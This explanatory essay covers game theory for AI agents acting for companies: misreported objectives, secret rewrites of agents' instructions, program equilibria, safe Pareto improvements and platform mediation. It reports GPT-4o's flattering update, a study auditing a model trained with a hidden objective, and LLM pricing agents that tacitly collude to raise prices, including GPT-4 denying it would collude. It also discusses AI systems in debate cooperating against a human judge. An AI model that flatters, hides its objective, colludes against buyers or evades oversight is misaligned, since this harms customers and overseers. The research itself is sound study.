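Playing bottom is dominant for the first agent. The second user does better with left if the first agent plays bottom, and with right if it plays top. If both users are honest, the first agent learns to play bottom, the second learns to play left, and the first user gets 2. But the first user would get 3 if its agent played top and the second agent responded with right.

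The first user can move play in that direction by claiming that the outcome worth 1 is worth 5. Its agent then plays top 50% of the time on average, the second agent plays right 75% of the time, and the first user's true average payoff rises to 3. This payoff approaches 3.5 as the false figure grows. The second user can then do better by reporting a payoff of 3 as slightly less than 4. Once both misreport, the agents play top and right almost all the time. The first user gets nearly 3 and the second nearly 4, so both do better than they would with honest reports.

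Kolumbus and Nisan prove a general version for two-player games in which one player has a dominant strategy. That player gains by misreporting if the range of possible reports is wide enough and the honest outcome differs from the *Stackelberg outcome*, which results when that player commits to an action first and the other responds. The player can tell its agent that the action it would like to commit to is dominant. Its agent then learns to play that action, and the other agent learns to respond to it.

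The prisoner's dilemma gives users no such incentive. If one company commits to cooperating, the other company's selfish agent hoards and the first company earns 0. If it commits to hoarding, the other agent also hoards and the first company earns 1, the same as with honest reports. No false report can help a company whose opponent has an honest, selfish agent, because that agent will hoard whatever the report. Honest reports are therefore an equilibrium between the companies, even though each earns 1 instead of 3.

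However, a company can gain by misreporting payoffs to its own agent if the other company's agent is a matching agent. Suppose company 2's agent has a bonus of 1.5, so it is willing to cooperate if company 1's agent cooperates at least two thirds of the time. Company 1 could tell its own agent that hoarding is slightly better against a cooperator and that cooperating is much better against a hoarder. In the only equilibrium of the game with these reported payoffs, company 1's agent cooperates two thirds of the time and company 2's agent cooperates almost always. Company 1 earns about 3.33 on average, while company 2 earns about 2.

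With a bonus of 10, company 2's agent would tolerate much more hoarding, and company 1 could earn about 3.9 while company 2 earned 0.3. A bonus barely above 1 would leave almost nothing to exploit, but two matching agents would then cooperate only if each were nearly certain the other would too. The equilibrium at 3, 3 in the design game's table also depends on the list of objectives being short, because if company 1 could choose this more exploitative objective, it would prefer it to matching even when both objectives were visible.

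Matching agents that learn from repeated play may also fail to reach a stable result. Kolumbus and Nisan's main results concern games with a single equilibrium, but two matching agents have more than one. They prove that in this case the average play of some no-regret learners keeps moving back and forth between two outcomes. A developer then can't predict the payoff from a matching objective without knowing how both agents learn.

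### Misreporting between competing firms

In the first example, false reports helped both users. They usually hurt both firms in Cournot competition over output. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms that each have a true cost of 1/2 per unit, while the market price is 1 minus total output. Each firm reports a cost to its agent:

| Costs reported to the agents | Output of each firm | Price | True profit of each firm |
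|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2 (honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| Firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2 is honest | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| Both report 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |
| Both report 5/8 | 1/8 and 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/32 and 1/32 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its own agent produce too much. This lowers the price, but it also leads the other firm's agent to produce less. If firm 2 is honest, firm 1 does best by reporting a cost of 3/8, which raises its profit from 1/36 to 1/32. Firm 2 has the same incentive. In the only equilibrium, both firms report 2/5 and each earns 1/50, 28% less than if both had been honest.

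In the last row, the firms cooperate by both overstating their costs as 5/8. Their agents then produce less, and the firms share the profit of a monopoly. But if firm 2 reported 5/8, firm 1 would earn the most by reporting about 0.34, which would raise its profit by more than half, to about 0.049. So the firms face a dilemma in choosing their agents' objectives, as the delivery companies do when they can choose only selfish or prosocial agents.

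This doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. With two firms, linear demand and constant unit costs, honest reporting is an equilibrium only if neither firm has production costs or if at least one firm would produce nothing when both report honestly. A firm with a large cost advantage can even gain in the end by understating its cost enough to drive the other firm out of the market.

A third type of game resembles matching pennies, in that one player wants the two agents' actions to match and the other wants them to differ. Each user can often gain by misreporting while the other is honest, but when both have settled on their best reports, each earns what it would have earned if both had been honest. A developer's freedom to choose an objective can therefore help both sides, hurt both or make no difference, depending on the game.

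### Cooperative objectives that clash

Developers can all choose cooperative objectives and still get a bad result, because they may disagree about what counts as cooperation. At the depot, cooperation has meant booking only the hours a company needs. Suppose instead that ten spare hours come up each week and either company could use all ten. The large company has 30 vans and the small one has 10. A fair division could give each company five hours, or give each van an equal share, so that the large company gets 7.5 hours and the small one gets 2.5.

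Each agent claims the share that its developer considers fair. If the claims add up to more than ten hours, the booking system rejects both. The table shows the hours each company gets, with the large company first:

| | Small company's agent wants equal shares | Small company's agent wants shares by fleet size |
|---|---|---|
| **Large company's agent wants equal shares** | 5, 5 | 5, 2.5 |
| **Large company's agent wants shares by fleet size** | 0, 0 | 7.5, 2.5 |

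If each developer picks the standard that favours its own company, the large company's agent claims 7.5 of the ten hours, the small company's agent claims 5, and neither gets anything. Neither agent is trying to exploit the other. Each would have divided the hours successfully with an agent that used the same standard, so a developer that tests its agent only against copies of that agent will not find the problem.

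It is an equilibrium for both companies to use equal shares, and also for both to use fleet size, but the companies disagree about which is better. A company could instruct its agent to give way whenever the standards conflict. This would avoid the rejected claims but leave the company with the division it likes less. Each company would therefore prefer the other to have the flexible agent, and if neither has one, both lose.

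Matching agents, which cooperate with cooperators, can turn this disagreement into a longer conflict. If the large company's agent thinks the small company's fair share is 2.5 hours, it will treat a claim of 5 hours as hoarding and hoard in response. The small company's agent will then see this response as hoarding, which confirms its view that the large company is greedy. As a result, the two agents may never cooperate.

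Even agents with the same standard can clash if their beliefs differ. Suppose both agents divide hours by fleet size, but the small company's agent thinks ten of the large company's vans are out of service. It then claims a third of the hours, the large company's agent claims three quarters, and the system again rejects both claims. Differences in belief matter even more when agents make threats. If one agent commits to a threat because it expects the other to give in, but the other thinks the threat is a bluff, the first will carry it out and both may be worse off.

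The companies can avoid such clashes if they agree on a standard before they deploy their agents. The standard may only need to cover how to divide spare hours and which records to use when counting vans, and the agents' objectives can still differ. Both companies have a reason to agree, since any division of the ten hours is better for them than having both claims rejected, but they still have to bargain over which one to choose.

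## What would hold developers to objectives they can revise?

Suppose the delivery companies have agreed on a standard and deployed matching agents that cooperate. Either company can still rewrite its agent's instructions. Whether it benefits from doing so depends on how long the other agent takes to react.

Let N be the number of weeks for which the companies will still share the depot. Let L be the number of weeks for which the other agent keeps cooperating after one company secretly switches to a selfish objective. The company that switches earns 4 in each of those L weeks and 1 in each of the others, so it gets

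4L + (N − L) = N + 3L.

Without the switch, it gets 3N over the remaining N weeks. Switching raises that total only if L, the number of weeks before the other agent reacts, is more than two thirds of N. With 30 weeks left, the other agent would have to miss the change for more than 20 weeks. If it reacts after one week, switching brings 33 instead of 90.

A company that discounts later earnings is easier to tempt. Let γ again be the weight it puts on next week's earnings relative to this week's, and suppose there is no fixed end date. The switch pays if γ^L is below one third. If γ is 0.99, the other agent would have to miss the change for 110 weeks. If γ is 0.9, 11 weeks are enough. A company may have a low γ because it might leave the depot soon.

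A known end date is a bigger problem, because the company can choose when to switch. It does best by switching L weeks before the end, when the other agent no longer has time to react, and it gains 1 in each of those weeks. Faster detection shrinks this gain but can't remove it, since no agent can punish what happens in the last week. The other company can foresee the switch and switch a little earlier itself. If both repeat this reasoning back to the first week, they never cooperate.

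A company might also plan to switch back later. If the other agent cooperates again only after L weeks of good behaviour, the returning company gains L while it hoards and then loses 3L while it earns nothing. But if the other agent resumes cooperating as soon as the company announces a fix, the company keeps what it gained in every week its hoarding went undetected.

Agents usually see bookings and have to infer objectives from them, so reacting quickly is risky. Suppose a matching agent books extra hours by mistake in one week out of ten. On average, a partner that stops cooperating after one bad week will stop after 10 weeks, one that waits for two bad weeks in a row will stop after 110, and one that waits for three in a row will stop after 1,110. A company loses little by waiting for three if the companies expect to share the depot for years. However, a company that knows the rule can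 revise its agent's objective to avoid triggering it. If the partner waits for two bad weeks in a row, an agent can hoard every second week without ending cooperation, which earns its company an average of 3.5 a week and leaves the other company with 1.5.

### Rewriting a public commitment in private

A company could publish its agent's terms to reassure the other company. Terms can work as a commitment when they are visible, but mostly not when they are hidden. The situation is less clear-cut when everyone sees the original terms but nobody sees a later rewrite.

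Suppose a company uses a human booking clerk and publicly promises the clerk 2 for every week without extra bookings. In such a week, the clerk gets 2 and the company keeps 1. Once the other company relies on this promise, the first company and its clerk can cancel the contract, hoard bookings, and divide 4 instead of 3. The company might take 1.5 and the clerk 2.5, so both gain. The other company can work this out in advance, so the published contract doesn't reassure it.

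Economists call a contract *renegotiation-proof* if the employer and the delegate would never both gain by replacing it. In a single encounter at the depot where both know the payoffs, no contract that requires restraint is renegotiation-proof, because hoarding always raises their combined payoff by 1. Publishing such a contract then has no more effect than hiding it.

This result has exceptions. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) analyses two-stage games, where renegotiation-proof contracts can keep some force if the employer and the delegate have different information, because the two may then fail to find a rewrite that both will accept. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* considers two firms that compete on quantity and can renegotiate their managers' contracts before the final terms become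 common knowledge. These contracts keep their strategic value, and the highest joint profit is among the possible equilibria. So the rewrites that undermine a commitment are those the other side doesn't learn about.

Corts and Neher (2006), in *Credible Delegation*, find that a company can credibly commit itself by delegating to other firms, even when the contracts are hidden or renegotiable, but only if it delegates to several firms with separate owners. Each firm knows that the company may rewrite the others' contracts, and this limits the terms the firm will accept.

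An AI agent is a weaker safeguard than the clerk, because the clerk has to agree to new terms, while a company can rewrite its agent's instructions without anyone else's consent. The company could give the model's vendor a veto over changes, but a vendor that depends on the company's fees has a reason to approve those changes.

### What outsiders can check

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the behaviour of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The model became noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April. It had not announced the change beforehand because it expected the effect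 to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had contained too little information.

Users noticed the flattery within days, but they learned about the new reward only because OpenAI told them. The flattery was a mistake, not an attempt to exploit anyone, and a very large number of people were using the model at once. A delivery company that sees one set of bookings a week has much less evidence for detecting a changed objective.

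An outsider can establish different things about a model's version, its instructions and its objective. Outsiders normally have only the developer's word for which version is running. If the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, an outsider can run a copy and compare its answers with those of the service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published weights. A closed model has no public copy, so outsiders can only compare its answers over time.

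Some developers publish the standing instructions of their own chat products, but a company that rents a model writes its own instructions and doesn't have to show them to anyone. Some processors can help by signing a digital fingerprint of the software they have loaded. If the fingerprint covers the model's weights and instructions, a partner can check that neither has changed since last week, without having to understand them. But harmless updates also change the fingerprint, and the check is useless if the company makes its real bookings through another system.

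The objective is the hardest thing to verify because it isn't written down anywhere in the weights. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed. A rival delivery company would usually have even less access.

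Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, prefer commitments that others can check by watching the players' actions. A court or the risk of a damaged reputation can enforce a promise about bookings, but enforcing a promise about what an agent wants requires a detailed view of how it makes decisions.

### Programs that read each other's code

If agents can read each other's code, a developer gains nothing by revising its agent, because the other agent reads the revised version and can respond to it. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs, each able to read the other, where neither developer gains by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is two programs that each cooperate only with an exact copy of itself.

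Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this equilibrium too fragile for most practical uses, because developers with different needs will write different code. At the depot, one program might list 30 vans and the other 10. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them.

A simpler design cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. The 1% keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Their chain of simulations ends after 100 steps on average, when one program cooperates unconditionally, and every other program in the chain copies that cooperation. A program that always hoards meets cooperation only 1% of the time and earns 1.03 on average. The two developers can use quite different code, as long as their programs cooperate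 when simulated.

This works only if the simulation is faithful enough that a program can't tell it from a real booking. Otherwise the program could cooperate in the simulation and hoard in the real booking. Not knowing which one it is in can itself deter a program from hoarding. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that a financial regulator could run copies of trading agents in a simulated market and fine their owners real money for harmful strategies. Suppose the depot's owner did this and simulated one week in ten. Hoarding would gain a company 1 in each of the nine real weeks, so a fine above 9 in the simulated week would make it unprofitable.

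Readable code does not determine which agreement the developers reach. One company could submit a program that hoards 60% of the time against a program that always cooperates, and hoards all the time against anything else. If the other company accepts by submitting the program that always cooperates, it earns 1.2 and the first company earns 3.6. If it refuses, it earns 1. The lopsided agreement can therefore be an equilibrium. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

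The danger is greater when verification takes time. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees the conflict. In that case, a commitment that someone can revise is better than an irrevocable one.

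The players can reduce this risk by giving up options in small steps and checking each step before taking the next. Conitzer and Oesterheld call this disarmament, by analogy with nuclear warheads. Giving up hoarding all at once would leave a delivery company exposed. It could instead commit to hoard in at most 90% of weeks, wait until the other company has verifiably done the same, and then go to 80%. Against a company that still hoards, each step lowers its payoff by 0.1 a week, and it gains 0.3 when the other follows. If players can limit how often they use an action, cooperation is always attainable in theory. If they can only remove whole actions, cooperation is sometimes unattainable, and working out whether it is attainable can be computationally very hard. In both cases the steps have to be irreversible.

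### Objectives that make a conflict harmless

In the prisoner's dilemma, everybody can predict that the agents will defect without a deal, so mutual cooperation is clearly better for both. In other games, nobody knows what the agents would have done, and each developer may expect to come out ahead. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for new instructions that leave no developer worse off whatever the agents would otherwise have done. They call these *safe Pareto improvements*.

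In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each leaves the decision to a representative. Each representative chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both representatives raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they go to war and each country loses 5.

The countries can jointly instruct their representatives not to raise armies, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were still a war:

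| Representatives' choices | Score for each representative | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives' scores are unchanged, so they should make the same demands as before. The countries' payoffs improve if both representatives demand the desert, and are otherwise unchanged. Neither country has to estimate the chance of war or agree on who deserves the oil.

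The argument assumes that representatives ignore strictly dominated actions and play two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that names and context can affect how people play, which would break the second assumption. They could also affect a language model, because it reads a description of the game and not only the payoffs.

Each country also has a strong incentive to revise the new instructions. If one secretly lets its representative raise an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore make each country's instructions conditional on the other's. A representative follows the new instructions if the other side's program is analogous, and otherwise sends the army to claim the desert. They prove that such arrangements can be program equilibria if each player gets at least as much by default as it could guarantee itself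 against a hostile opponent. A safe Pareto improvement is a better deal for developers, but they still need a way to commit to it.

### Why a safe improvement might not be adopted

A developer that knows a clash will be harmless may make larger demands. In the dispute over ten spare charging hours, the large company claims either 5 or 7.5 hours, the small one claims either 5 or 2.5, and both get nothing if the claims total more than ten. Suppose they agree that after a clash each will get what it would have got by giving way, which is 5 hours for the large company and 2.5 for the small one. Neither company then gains anything by giving way, so both will choose agents that insist on the larger share. If the large company had expected the small one to back down and leave it 7.5 hours, it would lose by signing the agreement.

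The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a party should therefore make the same demands as it would if the other side had not agreed to the improvement, a condition it calls *participation independence*. Agreeing then does not expose the other side to greater demands. But to check the condition, the other side has to know what the first party would have demanded without the agreement, which is harder than checking the first party's current instructions.

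*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the improvement into the agents' programs. When two programs would otherwise fail to coordinate, they replace the bad outcome with one that is better for both. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, each agent prefers to take part under certain conditions, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully given in to the others. The conditions include precise knowledge of how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments, and restrictions on what each agent believes about opponents that refuse to take part. The parties may still disagree about which of several safe improvements to adopt, which would bring back the original bargaining problem.

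Developers could rule out such arrangements by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule forbidding an AI to change its own values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against an AI acquiring bad aims, but it could stop the AI from adopting a harmless substitute objective if no human could be reached.

### Doing without hidden objectives

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid the need to verify objectives by having the players first play a *token game*. Both players promise which real actions and payments will follow from each pair of announcements, and then each announces a move that has no effect in itself. Others can check the announcements, the actions and the payments, so it doesn't matter if a developer secretly revises its agent's objective.

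The drawback is that a clash has to remain harmful. The representatives in the desert had scores that differed from their countries' payoffs, so they could dread an outcome that was harmless to their countries. Players in a token game act on their real payoffs, so they would announce bolder moves if a clash became harmless. Nobody could then be sure that the new game was an improvement.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid much of this by having the players sell an outsider the right to the value they would otherwise lose. In one version of Chicken, each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The best possible total is 6. The players promise to always carry out an outcome worth 6 in total, whatever they announce. They then use payments to give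 each player what the announced moves would have earned in the original game. If both announce that they dare, each must end up with −9, for a total of −18, which leaves a surplus of 24. They pay this surplus to an investor who bought the right to it beforehand.

If the investor expects each player to dare one time in six, this right is worth 24/36, or two thirds. The players share that sum whatever happens, and their average total rises from 5⅓ to 6. Daring is as risky as before, so their reasons for choosing it haven't changed.

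The scheme's requirements may be hard to meet in practice. The players must be able to make large payments, the investor must have no influence over their moves, and the players must not learn the price before they play. They must also be unable to make other commitments before the sale, because promising to dare more often could raise the price.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of safe improvement, but not the sale to an investor, on random two-player games with three to nine actions per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Token games with payments between the players produced larger improvements than earlier methods, and produced them much more often. They also gave the players more to disagree about, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other. Improvements based on changed objectives tended to be easier to agree on, but those are the ones that require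 seeing inside the agents.

### Mediating the choice of agents

A platform that hosts the agents can see things about each company that the other companies cannot. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose that such a platform should act as a mediator and influence which agents people deploy, before those agents interact.

In their example, two parties use agents to bargain over a contract. Each chooses a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. Player 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the bargaining slightly more efficient but gives player 2 a larger share of the proceeds. After costs, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's number first:

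| | Player 1: strong | Player 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2: strong, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Player 2: cheap, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Player 2: strong, tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Player 2: cheap, tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Player 1's dominant strategy is to use the cheap model, and player 2's is to use the cheap model with the tool. Each then earns 3.90. If both used strong models without the tool, they would earn more: 3.91 for player 1 and 4.23 for player 2.

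If the platform bans the tool, both players still choose cheap models and earn 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table, but player 2 earns 0.05 less and so has a reason to oppose the ban.

A payment could achieve the same result without making either player worse off. Under the k-implementation price formula, the platform needs to pay player 2 only 0.05 to give up the tool, plus a promise that it never has to keep. Getting both players to use strong models without the tool would cost 1.74, about five times the resulting gain of 0.34, because each player would have a strong incentive to deviate. So although both players prefer that outcome to the equilibrium, it is a poor target for subsidies here, and a platform would do better to aim for cheap models without the tool.

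Madmon and Tennenholtz also apply their approach to data from GLEE, a benchmark in which language models bargain with each other. Two people, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models. The payoff for each pair is its average result across many bargaining situations. In the only equilibrium without mediation, Alice uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a total payoff of about 0.073.

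If the platform allows only Google's Gemini models and excludes Gemini 1.5 Flash, the total in the new equilibrium is 11.26% higher. The exclusion is essential because, with Gemini 1.5 Flash on the list, there is another equilibrium in which both choose it and the total is lower than without any restriction. Because a restriction can also lower the total, a platform needs good data on how the models perform against each other before it restricts the choice.

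The platform can also leave all 13 models available, recommend a pair at random from a chosen set, and offer vouchers to users who follow the recommendation. This raises the total by 29.6%, to 0.0952. The vouchers cost 0.0073 on average, which reduces the net improvement to about 20%.

These percentages come from calculations on recorded results. No platform has tried the scheme on real users, who might not follow the recommendations. The models in the data are also well behind current ones. Each new model changes the payoffs, so the platform would have to measure them again and recalculate its vouchers.

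The case study also treats a model's name as a full description of the agent. A platform that runs the agents can make sure that nobody secretly swaps the model or turns on a banned tool. But a user can still make the recommended model bargain much harder by changing its instructions. The platform could record the instructions and pay vouchers only while the instructions stay the same, but it would then have to decide which changes to allow.

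Madmon and Tennenholtz concede that restrictions can discourage useful innovation and that some participants may lose even when the total payoff rises. They suggest requiring that a scheme leave nobody worse off, or limiting how much anyone can lose. The platform's own interests are another difficulty, since a platform that sells Gemini models, for example, would profit from a rule that allows only those models. The platform can also revise its rules after the companies depend on them. If it stops paying for restraint, player 2 will turn the tool back on.

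## When does removing the dilemma harm people outside the game?

When two delivery companies stop hoarding hours at a depot, their customers probably gain too. Other dilemmas protect people outside the game. Two shops that sell similar goods would both profit from high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the other, which keeps prices lower for their customers. A payment, contract or objective that removes this temptation makes the shops richer at the customers' expense. The two firms in the Cournot design game would also have gained at their buyers' expense if both had overstated their costs.

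### A dilemma that protects buyers

Economists who test pricing software often use the same simple market. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to supply, and together they can sell at most 100 units per round. If each firm maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge about $1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92, the monopoly price.

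Suppose the sellers can choose only between these two prices. The table gives their profits in dollars per round. The buyers' gain is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, according to the standard formula for this kind of demand:

| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Buyers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| Only seller 1 charges $1.47 | 36.8 | 11.8 | 59.0 | 107.6 |
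| Both charge $1.92 | 33.75 | 33.75 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

The low price is dominant, since it earns 36.8 instead of 33.75 against a high price and 22.3 instead of 11.8 against a low one. The sellers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same order of payoffs for a market with a different demand formula.

If both sellers "cooperate" by charging $1.92, their joint profit rises by 22.9 but the buyers lose 38.8, so the total for everyone falls by 15.9. Some buyers pay more, and others go without, as sales fall from 94 units to 73.

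### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Sellers can escape this dilemma without a contract if they meet repeatedly, as the delivery companies can. If each responds to a rival's price cut by competing in every later round, they can sustain the monopoly price as long as they value the next round's profit at least about 40% as much as this round's.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether software would discover such a strategy by itself. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates what each action will eventually earn in each situation. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round's prices. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. Average final profits were between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level to the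 monopoly level, although the programs could not communicate and nobody had told them to avoid competition.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program that learns badly may miss a chance to undercut. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether the programs punished price cuts, and found that they responded to a cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually returned to the old level. When next round's profit counted only 35% as much as this round's, the extra profit fell to 16% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Programs without memory, which can't punish price cuts, also earned little extra profit.

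In a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 rounds to settle, or more than a year and a half if they set one price a minute, though prices began to rise much earlier.

### Language models that set prices

Language models can start setting prices without this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the previous 100 rounds, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or price wars.

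The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In the cautious version, they told the agent not to undermine profitability. In the aggressive version, they reminded it that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both. The aggressive version led to an average price of $1.69, while the cautious one led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level.

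Reasoning about avoiding a price war partly explained the agents' high prices. Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent then charged more. In February 2026, they repeated the cautious version with GPT-5.2, a model two years newer, and the average price was $1.79, about 70% of the way to the monopoly price.

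Other models collude less. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the cautious instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the aggressive instructions, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

### What keeps prices high

Keppo and colleagues question whether such results would survive in real markets, where sellers differ. They gave agents based on DeepSeek-R1 different time horizons and different access to the rival's past prices, and also varied the opponents:

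| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less price data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Adding a third seller didn't protect buyers either. Field evidence also links similarity between sellers to higher margins. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors used it.

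This complicates the idea that a vendor with a large market share should make its agents cooperative. Companies that rent the same model and give it the same goal are the most likely to cooperate at the depot, and also to keep their prices high.

The effect of patience may depend on how the instructions express it. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, two short-sighted agents priced competitively. But when Fish and colleagues merely told agents that earlier profit is better than later profit, the average price hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

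What an agent can see also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which the goods are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most of the older learning programs ended near the competitive price. Language models that set a price every round after reading the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high. Language models that saw only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds competed and drove prices down.

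Bichler and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products. The two changes that lowered prices most were hiding the rival's price and replacing the full history with a summary, though results varied widely across the five runs of each version. Visible prices let sellers respond to undercutting, just as visible bookings let matching agents at the depot respond to hoarding, so the same transparency can hurt buyers in a market.

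### What competition law covers

Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements. A contract that required a seller to compensate its rival for undercutting it would be such an agreement. There is no explicit agreement when two programs each learn to keep prices high, or when two companies each happen to give their agents an objective that includes the other's profits. The law is therefore better placed to stop harmful contracts between sellers than harmful objectives.

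The companies may not know what their agents are doing. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no.

US enforcers have signalled that ignorance is a poor defence. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement at the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". The department has also pursued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to Keppo and colleagues, that case targeted information sharing between competitors, and their results suggest that unequal access to data weakens coordination. But neither the speech nor a case about shared data settles how the law should treat programs that reach high prices independently.

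### Whose welfare enters the sum

So far, the prosocial weight has applied to the players' total payoff, which in a market is the sellers' joint profit. In the two-price game, a seller that undercuts gains 3.0 and lowers joint profit by 18.9, so the selfishness level is only 0.16, compared with 0.5 at the depot. An agent that values a dollar of its rival's profit at 14 cents of its own has no reason to undercut a high price.

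With any price available, the effect is more gradual. The table gives the equilibrium of a single round when both agents have the same objective:

| Each agent maximises | Price | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' gain | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own profit | $1.47 | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| Its own profit plus half the sellers' total | $1.62 | 56.2 | 57.5 | 113.7 |
| The sellers' total | $1.92 | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |
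| Its own profit plus half of everyone's total | $1.45 | 42.8 | 73.5 | 116.3 |

A weight of 1/2 on the sellers' total raises the price to $1.62 without any threats, messages or memory. An authority that looked for punishments, as Calvano and colleagues did, would find none, even though the buyers would lose 14.0 a round. If the two delivery companies also compete for customers, a general concern for each other's earnings could stop their agents from hoarding chargers but also make them raise delivery fees.

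If the sum also includes the buyers, the same weight of 1/2 lowers the price slightly, to $1.45, instead of raising it. But this reduces the sellers' combined profit by 1.8 a round, so they have no financial reason to choose that weighting. An agent that maximized only everyone's total would charge $1, the cost of supply. The total would then be 117.6, barely more than under ordinary competition, and the sellers would earn nothing.

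The sum does not determine who should get the gains. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price costs buyers $1.69 for every dollar that sellers gain. That is a net loss if a dollar counts equally for everyone, but an improvement to someone who values a buyer's dollar at less than 59 cents of a seller's. A designer who thinks the buyers are poorer and need the money more would object to high prices more strongly than one who counts everyone's dollars equally.

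The people outside the game can include users of AI agents and human judges, as well as ordinary buyers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers each learn, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, which harms the agents' users. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that some approaches to AI safety rely on competition between AI systems, for example by having two systems argue against each other before a human judge. If those systems cooperated, the judge could lose the protection the competition was meant to provide. Tewolde therefore wants tests of cooperation to record who benefits and who is harmed.

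### Adding outsiders' losses to the payoffs

None of this rules out changing payoffs, because a designer can add the outsiders' losses to the agents' objectives, or an authority can include them in a fine. Garra tried the second approach. In each round, a simulated regulator set a probability of detection by comparing prices with the competitive and monopoly levels. It multiplied that probability by each seller's accumulated overcharge and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula.

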